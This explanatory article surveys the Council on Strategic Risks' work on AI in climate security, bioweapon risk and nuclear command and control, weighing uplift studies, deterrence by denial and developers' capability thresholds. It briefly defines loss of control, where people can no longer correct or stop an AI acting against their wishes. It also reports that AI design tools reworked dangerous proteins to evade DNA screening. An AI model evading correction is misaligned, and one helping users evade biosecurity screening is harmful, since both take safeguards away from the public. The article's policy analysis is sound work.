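# The Council on Strategic Risks and its Converging Risks Lab on AI, biological weapons, nuclear command and climate

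## The Council, its Converging Risks Lab and the path from climate to AI

The Council on Strategic Risks is a nonprofit, non-partisan security policy institute in Washington, DC. Its staff study dangers that could overwhelm governments, chiefly climate change, biological threats, nuclear war and, more recently, artificial intelligence. They look in particular at how these dangers make one another worse. Francesco Femia and Caitlin Werrell founded the Council in 2017 as a parent body for work they had begun at the Center for Climate and Security, which they set up in 2010.

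The Council has three institutes. The Center for Climate and Security treats climate change as a security problem. The Janne E. Nolan Center on Strategic Weapons (the Nolan Center) covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Converging Risks Lab (the Lab) works on questions that cross those fields. The Center for Climate and Security (2019) still described the Lab as a "program" alongside two full centers. An early outline of the Lab's work survives in *Program areas at The Council on Strategic Risks*, an entry in Cause IQ's database of American nonprofits. In that outline, the Lab draws experts from the other institutes, and the only project listed is on climate, nuclear affairs and security. The division between institutes still matters when citing the Council on AI, because the Nolan Center does most of the Council's work on AI and biology, and the climate center does most of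 its work on AI and energy.

### Who speaks, and in what form

Three people speak about AI for the Council in 2026. Mallory Stewart, the chief executive, was the US assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control from 2022 to 2025, according to *Mallory Stewart*, a profile by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Stewart is also a senior fellow there. Caroline Baxter directs the Lab and its work on AI in national security and on how AI affects human cognition. Baxter previously oversaw education and training policy at the Pentagon and, before that, spent more than a decade at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Caroline Baxter*. Christine Parthemore, who was the Council's chief executive in 2020, speaks for the Nolan Center.

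Two earlier leaders of the Lab moved it towards technology. Natasha Bajema, a former director now at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, led projects on emerging technologies and nuclear decision-making, on nuclear energy and climate change, and on the long-term effects of nuclear weapons use. Yong-Bee Lim was deputy director of both the Lab and the Nolan Center before joining the Federation of American Scientists. He trained in biodefence, and his subjects include the convergence of AI and biology and the spread of laboratory technology to people outside large institutions. These careers are in arms control, defence and biosecurity, so the Council's work on AI draws more on expertise in institutions and weapons than on expertise in how models work.

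Most of what the Council publishes is short. Its policy papers, which it calls briefers, can make an argument and recommend measures, but their factual weight depends on the research they cite. Essays in outside outlets reach more readers and use about the same kind of evidence, with less room for sources. Webinars record what invited experts think. The newsletter and podcast are useful for tracing a position or a date, and the fellowships train people, but none of these test claims. The catalogue of the Center for Climate and Security does include original fieldwork, such as Peter Schwartzstein's 2023 study of climate, water and militias in southern Iraq, which the Center republished from a project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

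### Converging risks, worked out on climate

Converging risks are dangers from different fields, such as climate and nuclear weapons, that interact and make one another worse. The idea grew out of an older one, the "threat multiplier". *Climate Change as a "Threat Multiplier"* (Goodman and Baudu, 2023), a briefer from the climate center, traces that term to the Military Advisory Board of CNA, an American defence research organisation, in 2007. On this view, a drought makes it harder for a country to manage problems it already has, such as an insurgency and a weak government, but does not start a war by itself. Sherri Goodman led the board that coined the term, so the briefer is partly a history of her own idea, though it includes a section on the debate over the term.

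SIPRI's *Beyond a "Threat Multiplier"* (Hegazi, Remling and colleagues, 2022) argues that the phrase overemphasizes climate change, because social, economic and political conditions determine whether a climate shock leads to insecurity. If that is right, an official learns very little from hearing that a country faces two dangers until somebody explains how one leads to the other.

The Council's founders had tried to describe such pathways for nuclear risk. In 2016 the climate center began a programme on climate, nuclear affairs and security, with money from the MacArthur Foundation, and in May 2017 it gathered a working group in Virginia. The 24 named members included retired generals and admirals, former officials, academics and journalists. Parthemore and Janne Nolan, whose name the Nolan Center now bears, edited the result, the Center for Climate and Security's *A Framework for Understanding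 and Managing the Intersection of Climate Change* (2017). The method was structured conversation: people from separate fields compared trends, agreed on two "breaking points" to avoid (nuclear war and catastrophic climate change), and sorted the connections into five groups:

- security trends, such as worries that a civilian nuclear programme could turn into a weapons programme;
- social, political and economic disruption;
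- international rules and institutions;
- science, technology, talent and markets;
- particular conflict regions, where all the others meet.

Bangladesh is an example of the group's reasoning. Sea level rise and changes in Himalayan glaciers put pressure on a crowded country that also faces terrorist threats, while Russia helps its government to build nuclear reactors. The group worries that these pressures together will leave the reactors in a less stable place than their planners assumed. It made a similar case about Nigeria and about Jordan, which wanted nuclear power partly to desalinate water as refugees and a drier climate strained its supply. *The Promise and Peril of Nuclear Energy in a Climate Changed World*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs institute, also uses Nigeria to illustrate the convergence of climate-driven instability, pressure to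 decarbonise and investment in reactors.

In its report, the group claimed "strong evidence" for the five kinds of linkage but acknowledged that the exact chains of events are not well understood. Only "some in the group" sensed that a hotter world moves closer to wars that could turn nuclear. These statements are compatible if the evidence shows that the trends occur together and the causal claims are judgement. The editors added that the text did not necessarily reflect a consensus. The exercise was a sensible way to find questions that specialists miss, but it could not supply probabilities. The group's first recommendation was to write realistic scenarios for the likely crisis regions and game out which policies would steady them or make them worse. The Center for Climate and Security's *Amidst Growing Nuclear and Climate Threats, A New Series of Reports* (2018) announced the following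 year's instalment, which applied the framework to regions including South Asia and the Middle East.

By October 2020 the Council was asking the government to act on this thinking. Its briefer "Confronting Systemic Security Risks" proposed a dedicated White House strategy on biological, climate and nuclear threats, but not AI. The strategy was meant to provide leadership from the top and bring separate agencies into one planning process. The Center for Climate and Security's announcement, *The Council on Strategic Risks Offers Recommendations for the Next U.S. Administration* (2020), describes combining the analytic systems of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies with early warning from diplomats and development experts. PreventionWeb's *Confronting systemic security risks proposals for the next U.S. administration* (2020), a catalogue entry on a disaster-risk website, lists the briefer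 as four pages long, with steps for the first 100 days and the first year. That is too short to defend the proposals in much detail, and the Council pointed readers to longer papers on each threat.

Before it turned to AI, the Lab broadened the range of natural dangers it studied. *The Security Threat That Binds Us* (Schoonover, Cavallo and Caltabiano, 2021), written for the Lab, treated the breakdown of ecosystems as a security matter. *Navigating the Complex Intersections of Diverse Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bajema and Rezzonico, 2021) traced links among ecological disruption, climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. It argued that international institutions were not built to adapt to new risks within their own domains, let alone risks that cross several.

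Baxter also entered the field through climate. In *Want to Compete with China?* (2021), an essay for the online journal *Just Security*, Baxter and the climate center's Erin Sikorsky argued that Washington should help its Indo-Pacific partners with climate security because climate change is the threat those partners fear most. In a survey of Southeast Asian countries, climate change outranked military conflict by almost ten points, and in the Philippines by almost twenty. Those figures support the diplomatic argument well. The essay also claims that displacement breeds violence, but its only evidence is the deadly clashes at India's border barrier with Bangladesh, and India had reasons unrelated to climate for building that barrier.

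### AI, electricity and water

The climate center took up AI in a one-hour webinar on February 5, 2026, the first in a series that the Council's institutes planned for the year. The Lab was to follow with a webinar on human cognition and the Nolan Center with one on biological risks. The Center for Climate and Security's invitation, *Climate Change, Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Security*, listed three topics: the security implications of AI's demand for water and energy, AI's use in early warning, and whether AI would strengthen or undermine energy systems in a changing climate.

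*CCS Virtual Event on AI's Implications for Climate Security* (Fritzhand, 2026) summarised the answers. Costa Samaras directs an energy institute at Carnegie Mellon University and used to advise the White House on clean energy. Samaras called electricity the security infrastructure of this century and said that AI policy would dictate its future. Samaras thought AI could help expand renewable power and prepare for extreme weather, but only if researchers, civil society and policymakers pushed for that.

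Kyungmee Kim, a political scientist at the Swedish Defence University and a co-author of the SIPRI criticism of the term "threat multiplier", spoke from experience of fragile and conflict-affected places. Kim thought AI could help identify migration hotspots in Bangladesh and ease disputes over upstream waterways in China and Vietnam, but warned against treating it as a "silver bullet" and against building systems without partners in the Global South. By the reasoning of Kim's earlier work, the two warnings are connected, because a model may forecast where people will move, but whether the forecast prevents a conflict depends on who receives it and whether local people trust them.

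The Center for Climate and Security itself concluded only that whether AI's benefits outweigh its costs depends on the type of AI and how people use it, and that civil society, researchers and policymakers should steer it towards climate resilience. This is hard to dispute, but it gives little guidance on what to do. As of June 2026, the invitation and Fritzhand's summary were the only two posts under the Center's AI tag, so the Council had done more to open a discussion of the subject than to take a position on it.

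Writing from the Lab, Baxter published *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* in Just Security in March 2026. The article compares AI to plastics, which spread through ordinary life before anyone had counted the damage. By 1972, when scientists began to notice plastic debris in remote seas, industry and households relied on plastics, and removing them had become very hard. Baxter therefore wants rules that vary with risk, modelled on the European Union's AI Act, and wider public understanding of AI before the technology is equally entrenched. The article also mentions the power and water that data centres need, but only once, in a list of harms. The analogy is a good argument for acting early, since early rules are easier to introduce than late ones, but it doesn't help a regulator estimate the size of the energy problem.

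The Center had put a question about water and energy on the agenda, but Fritzhand reports no direct answer to it. The case that demand for water and energy could create a security problem has to rest on other people's work, and some steps in it are much better supported than others.

The demand is well supported, though the big numbers are projections. Servers run hot and operators use water to cool them, as Banahan and Wilkinson (2026) note in *Never Cool Enough*, a law review article. A Cornell analysis in *Nature Sustainability* estimated that AI servers in the United States could consume 731 to 1,125 million cubic metres of water by 2030 and add 24 to 44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to Particle.news' *Senators Press White House as Study Warns of AI Data Centers' Carbon*; better siting, cleaner power and efficient cooling would lower both. Data centres could use 580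 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2028, or 12 percent of American demand, according to *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026) by the campaign group Food & Water Watch. That figure covers all data centres, so AI accounts for only part of it.

Demand for electricity or water matters to security only if it causes a shortage somewhere. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, similarly argues that electricity use is a policy problem only when it raises household costs, makes the grid less reliable or harms the environment. It adds that data centres are not among the three largest drivers of growth in global demand, but that ranking is only limited reassurance because aquifers and grids fail locally. There is real evidence of local strain, but it is patchy. *Data Center Resource Consumption*, a legal article, cites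 reports of unsustainable and rising groundwater pumping in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centres in the world, but these reports do not by themselves establish how much of the pumping is for data centres.

Strain must then produce a grievance, and Tucson, Arizona, is a clear case. A resolution to sell land for a data centre there failed in a vote, mainly over fears of depleted groundwater and higher energy prices. The vote settled the matter, however. Grievance leads to violence only where institutions cannot absorb the dispute, and the literature on that step is mostly conjecture. McClearn (2026), in *Diverting Water and Continuing Violence*, a four-page workshop paper, raises the possibility for Colombia, where companies may build data centres in areas that armed conflict has already made fragile. Climate Diplomacy (2026) warns that new data centres in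 Ukraine could worsen instability for households headed by women. But Ukraine had lost 65 percent of its energy capacity by February 2026, and the added effect of data centres would be hard to detect amid the war's damage.

AI's dependence on power and water also creates a more direct security risk, one that doesn't require a shortage. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that saboteurs can stop a data centre by attacking the water and energy systems that feed it. In a survey it cites, 61 percent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to American data centres, up from 40 percent in 2024. The survey measures only concern, but data centres themselves have also been attacked. Just Security has published a legal analysis of Iranian attacks on Amazon data centres. On present evidence, the case for guarding AI's infrastructure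 is stronger than the case that its demand for water will start conflicts.

### A different "Converging Risks"

A search for the Lab's work on AI will also turn up *Converging Risks* (2026), a May report on AI and global security from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation separate from the Council. The Federation drew the report from meetings on biosecurity, cyber operations, nuclear risk and military AI that it held with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The report is easy to mistake for the Council's work because Lim moved from the Council to the Federation, and the Council also has a project with the institute on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

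The Federation's method is also more explicit than that of the 2017 working group. It treats risk as a product:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the actors who might do harm, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers weak points in systems and institutions, and consequence is the resulting damage. Because the formula multiplies these terms, a technology that raised each by half would more than triple the risk (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4). The Federation of American Scientists argues that AI may raise all three by giving attackers new abilities, making systems more opaque and leaving less time to respond. Without measured values, the formula can only help organize arguments, but the Federation also asks policymakers to name the evidence that would change their minds and to judge whether it would arrive in time.

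The formula helps separate two dangers that discussions of AI often treat as one. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. This is a familiar kind of threat with a new tool, and the tool only has to be capable. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. The Federation notes that threat and vulnerability are then harder to tell apart, because a weakness in human oversight lets the system itself become the threat. Loss of control is mainly a worry about AI much more autonomous than today's, including AGI.

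## Whether AI makes biological weapons easier to build

Using AI to help make a biological weapon would be misuse in the Federation's sense. The Council worked on biological weapons before it worked on AI, mostly through the Nolan Center, and its main texts on the subject mention AI only in passing. *Making Bioweapons Obsolete* (2020), which Singh, Parthemore and Weber prepared, records a workshop that the Council held in August 2019 with Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Bajema took part. In *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons* (2021), Parthemore and Weber set out a strategy of discouraging attacks by making them unlikely to succeed. The paper mentions AI only as a way for defenders to speed up genetic sequencing.

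More recently, the Council's leaders have taken up the subject at events. CNS's *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), the programme of an April conference in California, lists Stewart on the opening panel, and Catalyze's *Frontiers in Biosecurity* announces Parthemore as a panelist at an online seminar. Neither document includes their arguments, and a public record of the Nolan Center's own planned webinar on AI and biology is hard to find. Lim addressed the question more directly in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), but he had left the Council by then. Readers have to assemble the Council's case from these sources, most of which predate the models now in use.

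### Five barriers, and who gets past them

An attacker must want to use disease as a weapon, know how to do it, obtain the materials, have the practical skill to work with them, and produce and deliver enough to do harm. AI affects some of these requirements much more than others.

Lim gives intent as much weight as capability. He sees biology and AI as neutral tools, so he thinks analysts should watch changes in military doctrine, strategy and social norms as closely as the technology. The historical record fits this view. *Biosecurity 2026*, an annotated bibliography from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026), summarises a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people. We can't tell from the count whether few groups wanted such weapons or many wanted them and gave up. If many gave up, a tool that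 lowers barriers other than intent matters much more.

AI most clearly lowers the barrier posed by a lack of knowledge. In 2019 the workshop's participants thought that laboratories around the world could already edit genomes, but that scientists often did not know which changes would produce a given effect. The participants expected this gap in knowledge to shrink. Sandbrink (2023) distinguishes two kinds of AI. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly help people who know little, because they can explain and troubleshoot. Biological design tools propose new molecules or sequences, which mostly helps people who already know a lot. Experts at the Federation's roundtable in June 2025 made much the same distinction between spreading existing capability to more people and extending what skilled people can attempt.

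Materials have become easier to get for reasons that have little to do with AI. The price of synthetic DNA fell from about ten dollars per base pair (one "letter" of the code) in 2000 to under ten cents, though it has since levelled off. The main safeguard is that many suppliers screen orders against lists of known dangerous sequences, but AI can weaken it. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers showed in late 2025 that design tools could rework dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening missed them. An attacker would still have to turn such a design into something that works, and trained groups and states are more likely to manage this than beginners.

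Written instructions do not fully convey what specialists call tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by doing. Lalitha Sundaram, who studies biological risk at the University of Cambridge, doubts that instructions from a chatbot would be enough to produce a usable weapon, and calls the move from design to physical testing a "significant pinch point". She adds that scientists are working hard, for good reasons, to automate and standardise laboratory work, which could weaken this barrier. Singh and colleagues recorded the same worry in 2019, noting that automation lets less skilled people work more effectively, although standardisation also offers some control over what they do.

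So far, AI can help least with scale. The 2019 workshop's report warned that tools for creating or enhancing weapons were advancing and that delivery technology might not keep up.

On this argument, AI's effect depends on the kind of attacker. A novice gains knowledge but still faces the practical barriers. A trained group already has some of the skill, so better planning and troubleshooting may be what it lacks. A state can hire whomever it needs, so it gains mainly from design tools. Many of the 2019 participants ranked states as their highest concern, but most experiments since then have tested people with little or no training.

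### Better plans, unchanged laboratory results

The dispute is over "uplift", researchers' term for how much better someone does at a harmful task with AI than with the tools they already had. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

Early studies found that AI helped little, if at all. The Federation's report describes a RAND exercise in 2023 and 2024 in which teams planned biological attacks with a language model or with the internet alone. Experts who judged the plans found no statistically significant difference. OpenAI's own test of GPT-4 found at most a "mild uplift", which was also not significant. By July 2026, however, the Bipartisan Commission was reporting that in controlled trials, people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly better plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had a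 frontier model. The claim is plausible given how much models have improved, but the Commission gives no reference or numbers, so readers can't check how large the effect was or who took part.

The best evidence on practical work does not show that AI makes it easier. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. Because access was assigned at random, the result cannot be explained by keener or abler people choosing to use AI. The trial also measured what people did in the laboratory, which a written plan cannot show.

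Still, a trial of this size can miss a real effect. If it split its participants evenly and about half of the unaided group succeeded, it would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of roughly 23 percentage points, and would often have missed a smaller one. If only one unaided novice in twenty succeeded, it would usually have missed even a doubling of that rate. The result is therefore good evidence against a large effect on novices in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a modest one.

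AI can improve people's plans without improving their laboratory results, because planning and laboratory work are separate barriers. The effect on the overall danger depends on who receives the better plans. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who want a weapon, 100 can plan one properly and 100 have the laboratory skill. If the two abilities are unrelated, about ten people have both. If AI then doubles the number of capable planners without changing laboratory skill, and the new planners are a cross-section of the group, about 20 people have both abilities, even though a laboratory trial would have found no uplift. If the new planners all lack laboratory skill, the number stays at ten. The greatest danger from better planning therefore lies with people who already have some training, and a trial of novices provides little evidence about them.

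The models that Hong and colleagues tested are now more than a year old, and developers have released several generations since, so the results may not apply to current models. Sandbrink expected language models to become laboratory assistants that could work with images as well as text, which would bring them closer to conveying the tacit knowledge that is hard to get across in text alone. Lim cites a virology test on which models already match or exceed scientists with doctorates, but a high score on a test doesn't show that a model can help someone carry out an experiment.

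Research also lags behind the technology. One participant at the Federation's roundtable observed that the studies shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and had tested models from 2022. The February trial is more recent, but officials should not assume its result will hold for later models. Repeating the trial with current models, and with trained participants as well as novices, would be more useful than gathering more expert opinion.

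### The sceptics on states

Glenn Cross and Seth Carus make the fullest case against alarm about state programmes. In an October 2025 article, which Graham and colleagues summarise, Cross and Carus argue that talk of a coming biological arms race is overstated, because states have struggled to find practical military uses for biological weapons and any association with them is politically damaging. They accept that AI can lower some barriers, but they consider real-world testing and delivery the biggest obstacles. They say governments should concentrate intelligence and defences on a small number of "persistent problem actors".

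Cross co-wrote part of the reply. A few months earlier, he and Al Mauroni had argued that China could use its large civilian research base to develop weapons if its leaders chose to, though open sources do not prove that it has an active offensive programme. They worried less about mass attack than about limited, tailored effects during a regional war. Such uses would avoid the old military objection, because a weapon that is useless for devastating a city might still disrupt a base at the right moment. The 2019 workshop had drawn a similar distinction between terrorists, who would want mass casualties, and a rival state, which might prefer something small and stealthy that provokes an uncertain response. The two articles are compatible if the danger lies in a few determined states finding new uses for these weapons.

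AI design has advanced faster than some experts expected. Sundaram reports that in March 2025 the US National Academies judged that AI tools of the time could not create new viruses. By September 2026 scientists had used AI to produce novel viruses, according to Guerra (2026) in *Newly created viruses are a warning*. Guerra wants layered defences in place before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon. A new virus is not necessarily dangerous, and this work did not make testing or delivery easier. The result is compatible with Cross and Carus's main point, but it shows that a judgement about what AI cannot design may be out of date in less than two years.

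### Deterrence by denial with more attackers

Under Parthemore and Weber's strategy, defenders detect an unusual agent early and sequence it, which lets them produce diagnostic tests within weeks, and vaccines and treatments soon after. The outbreak then stays small. An adversary who expects that outcome has little reason to attack, even without a threat of punishment.

Defending against biological weapons has an advantage over threatening to punish attackers if AI increases the number of possible attackers. Punishment requires the victim to know who was responsible, and an attacker can disguise a biological attack as a natural outbreak. A vaccine works no matter who released the pathogen. Defences built on general methods also cover natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, so the money isn't wasted if no attack happens.

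But the deterrence half of the idea is weaker than the denial half. The participants in 2019 disagreed about whether a plausible defence would deter anyone, because some thought attackers might not reason logically or might act in desperation. They also disagreed about attribution (working out who carried out an attack). Some considered it unnecessary if the response was fast enough, while others thought it essential against states. These doubts grow as the range of potential attackers widens. If AI tripled the number of people able to attempt an attack and good defences persuaded half of them not to, attempts would still rise by half.

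Parthemore and Weber define success as denying an attacker mass effects, but a group that wants panic, or a state that wants a brief advantage in a crisis, may be content with much smaller effects.

The timetable is also demanding. Parthemore and Weber note that one COVID-19 vaccine candidate went to clinical trials in just over a month, and that the remaining steps took about 11 months instead of the usual ten years or more. Even at that speed, the disease had most of a year to spread, and by their count more than 650,000 Americans died in under two years. They blame politics more than technology for the failure, but an adversary would take account of both. Early warning has a poor record as well. BioWatch, the American system for detecting agents in city air, produced so many false alarms from harmless microbes that officials lost trust in it.

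Others have since widened the idea. In *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, DiEuliis and Giordano (2026) call denial a staple of defence but not enough by itself, because states can hide weapons work inside legitimate science. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard strategy by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), combines prevention, including controls on AI models, with detection, attribution and response. This broader approach seems right now that there are more attackers. Denial is still worth funding because it limits the damage from attacks that deterrence fails to prevent.

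### What the Council asked for, and what followed

In 2021 Parthemore and Weber addressed nearly all their recommendations to the executive branch:

- The administration should write deterrence by denial into its biodefence posture review and national defence strategy, and then into the directives of the Pentagon's Chemical Biological Defense Program, which develops detectors, protective equipment and treatments.
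- The Pentagon should restore funding for its Biological Threat Reduction Program, which works with partner countries, after a cut of nearly 45 percent.
- The Pentagon should hold more exercises like Able Response, which the United States and South Korea ran between 2011 and 2015, partly to make North Korea doubt that a biological attack would pay.
- The government should use its Nuclear Posture Review to stop relying on nuclear weapons to deter biological attacks.

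They thought this would require reversing budget cuts but no significant new programmes, and they gave no total cost. A second report from the Council and Sandia, which YubaNet (2021) announced, also recommended an industrial base that could produce countermeasures quickly and remain viable between emergencies. In 2023 Abi Olvera wrote for the Council about computer security in biology. Olvera wanted Congress to strengthen protection of health data, with the federal cybersecurity and health agencies working together, and wanted laboratories to follow federal security rules whether or not they receive federal money. None of these recommendations is directed at the companies that build AI models.

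The strategic language of denial has caught on. The National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* appeared in March 2026, sponsored by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. According to the agency, a panel at the launch discussed a "denial defense" involving the whole government. Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary who presented the framework, had moderated a session at the Council's 2019 workshop. It is plausible that the Council had some influence through him, though Parthemore and Weber themselves say that denial was in American thinking before the Council took it up.

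Federal funding and policy have been less consistent. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for requiring federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and for enforcing this rather than relying on voluntary promises. It also called for government evaluations of AI models for national security risks. The following month the health department ended 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, saying that such vaccines had failed to protect against upper respiratory infections. Parthemore and Weber had cited mRNA vaccines as proof that countermeasures could arrive fast enough to make an attack futile. The government has adopted the language of deterrence by denial, but dropping one of its quickest tools makes that deterrent less credible.

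### Developers' thresholds

AI companies start with the model. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for biology and chemistry, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapons and a higher one for help with novel kinds. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more advanced Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with that judgement but doubted that capability tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

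Anthropic's use of the lower threshold is consistent with the laboratory trial because the two rely on different standards of proof. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that several leading developers added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. A company can reasonably act on that possibility even when a trial finds no significant effect on the average participant. For the same reason, crossing a threshold does not show how much easier a weapon has become to build.

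Thresholds can stop help before it reaches an attacker, whereas most of the Council's remedies take effect after an agent has been released. They also give developers better evidence of a user's intent than air sensors or hospitals can. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. The cases are evidence that some people seek such help, but not that the answers would have worked. A company's safeguards also cover only its own models. Anyone can download an openly released model and run it without supervision, and its developer cannot recall it. The Council's defences apply whichever model an attacker used, and even if the attacker used no model at all.

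Neither approach settles what a government should do when a model reaches a risk threshold. The Bipartisan Commission found that, as of July 2026, no federal rule required developers to evaluate biological risk before releasing a model. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. International agreement on such triggers looks unlikely. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for a treaty-like agreement disconnected from reality. A domestic trigger would be easier to arrange. It could, for instance, require a developer whose model reaches a threshold to tell the officials who run disease surveillance and vaccine programmes, so that they can prepare while the safeguards still work.

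## AI in nuclear command and in officials' thinking

The main worry about AI and nuclear weapons is that it will mislead the governments that already have them, more than that it will help new attackers build them. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Stewart has spoken about AI in NC3, and Baxter has written about how AI affects officials' thinking. They make these arguments separately, but each strengthens the other.

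### From the sensor to the launch order

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes nuclear use as the end of a long process rather than a single decision. Shanahan is a retired US Air Force general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to analyse imagery with AI. AI could enter the process leading to nuclear use at any point. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed information into them.

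In early warning, AI might detect a missile launch in satellite or radar data sooner than an operator could. But no country has suffered a nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train and test such a system on simulations, and it may fail on something the simulations left out. An adversary could also feed the sensors false signals.

In intelligence analysis, a mistaken summary could make a rival's exercise look like preparation for war. Shanahan thinks language models may be a more immediate danger here than AI inside NC3. An analyst might use one for a routine assessment that later feeds into nuclear planning, without more senior officials knowing. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options. AI could also cause harm by working well. If it reliably found hidden submarines, the country that owns them might fear losing the ability to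 retaliate and have more reason to strike first.

Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, worries in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that AI used in planning will give commanders menus of responses that leave out creative ways to end a crisis. Decision support creates the same problem for leaders, who have less time to notice it. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's systems could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. The last use, launch authority, is the easiest to reject, and an error there would leave no person able to stop it.

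AI seems to have advanced furthest in analysis. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said AI was "now integral" to its mission of interpreting large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Yet Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to other uses of AI, though work on cybersecurity for NC3 continues. In 2025 Shanahan had found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. These accounts are consistent if AI now processes much of the data around the nuclear system but does not yet advise on using the weapons.

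### Stewart's case for managing the risk

Stewart's fullest public remarks on the subject date from July 2025, when the podcast Angry Planet interviewed her at a Chicago meeting of Nobel laureates and nuclear experts. In the interview, *Which Way to Armageddon?*, she treats AI's arrival in nuclear systems as more or less settled. She names three dangers: that AI could make decisions, be open to cyberattack, or hallucinate, producing convincing falsehoods. She thinks that cutting AI off entirely "is also a problem", and that governments should instead reduce the risks they can, build in resilience and keep re-evaluating the technology.

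Stewart also rejects the popular comparison between controlling AI and controlling nuclear weapons. She says AI's underlying capacity changes, while a nuclear weapon's stays the same even as weapons programmes change. If she is right, a safety test passed by one version of an AI system is weak evidence that the next version is safe, and a treaty that lists permitted systems would soon be out of date. She also fears that arms racing and a retreat from regulation will make every problem with AI worse.

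This judgement comes from a former arms control official, who was still in office when the United States and China made their 2024 statement on human control, and not from a Council policy paper. When Stewart says "we" are looking at how AI exacerbates risks and how to mitigate them, she is probably describing the Council's approach, but the interview contains no Council recommendation for NC3. Other records add little. The CNS programme for her panel at the April conference in California lists questions on whether terrorists could trigger nuclear use by spoofing and whether AI could help verify arms control agreements, but gives no answers. Lawfare, an online journal of national security law, lists her as a contributor, but an article by her there on nuclear AI is hard to find.

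The laureates at the Chicago meeting asked nuclear states to keep meaningful human control, to allow more time for decisions and to require at least two people for any decision to use nuclear force.

### Baxter's case about thinking

In *AI's Hidden National Security Cost*, a 2025 essay in Just Security, Baxter argues that regular use of generative AI may erode the critical thinking that national security work depends on. People keep a skill by using it on ordinary tasks. If they hand those tasks to a machine, they may need the skill only in a crisis, and by then they are out of practice.

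Baxter recalls having as many as thirteen meetings between eight and four as a Pentagon official, and often reading the papers while walking to them. The story shows why officials need to judge quickly, and that they depended on other people's summaries long before chatbots. But a colleague who wrote a summary has usually read the material and can answer questions about it.

The essay is also about future government recruits. Almost 30 percent of American white-collar workers already use AI daily or weekly, and these recruits will have used it since primary school. Some of them may never learn the skills that Baxter fears today's officials will lose.

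Three studies carry most of the argument:

- Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 tasks they had done with generative AI. People who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, and their effort moved from gathering information to checking and combining what the AI produced. These are self-reports from one moment, so they cannot show that anybody's ability declined. The danger of losing practice is the researchers' inference.
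- At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided while researchers recorded their brain activity. Those with ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions. Baxter calls the study controversial. A brain that does less while a tool does the work has not necessarily suffered lasting harm.
- Doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of those they performed without it afterwards. This comes closest to Baxter's claim because it measures what trained professionals can do unaided. But it is a before-and-after comparison, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

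The evidence makes skill loss plausible, but none of it comes from intelligence analysts or warning officers. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a narrower skill than judging an adversary's intentions.

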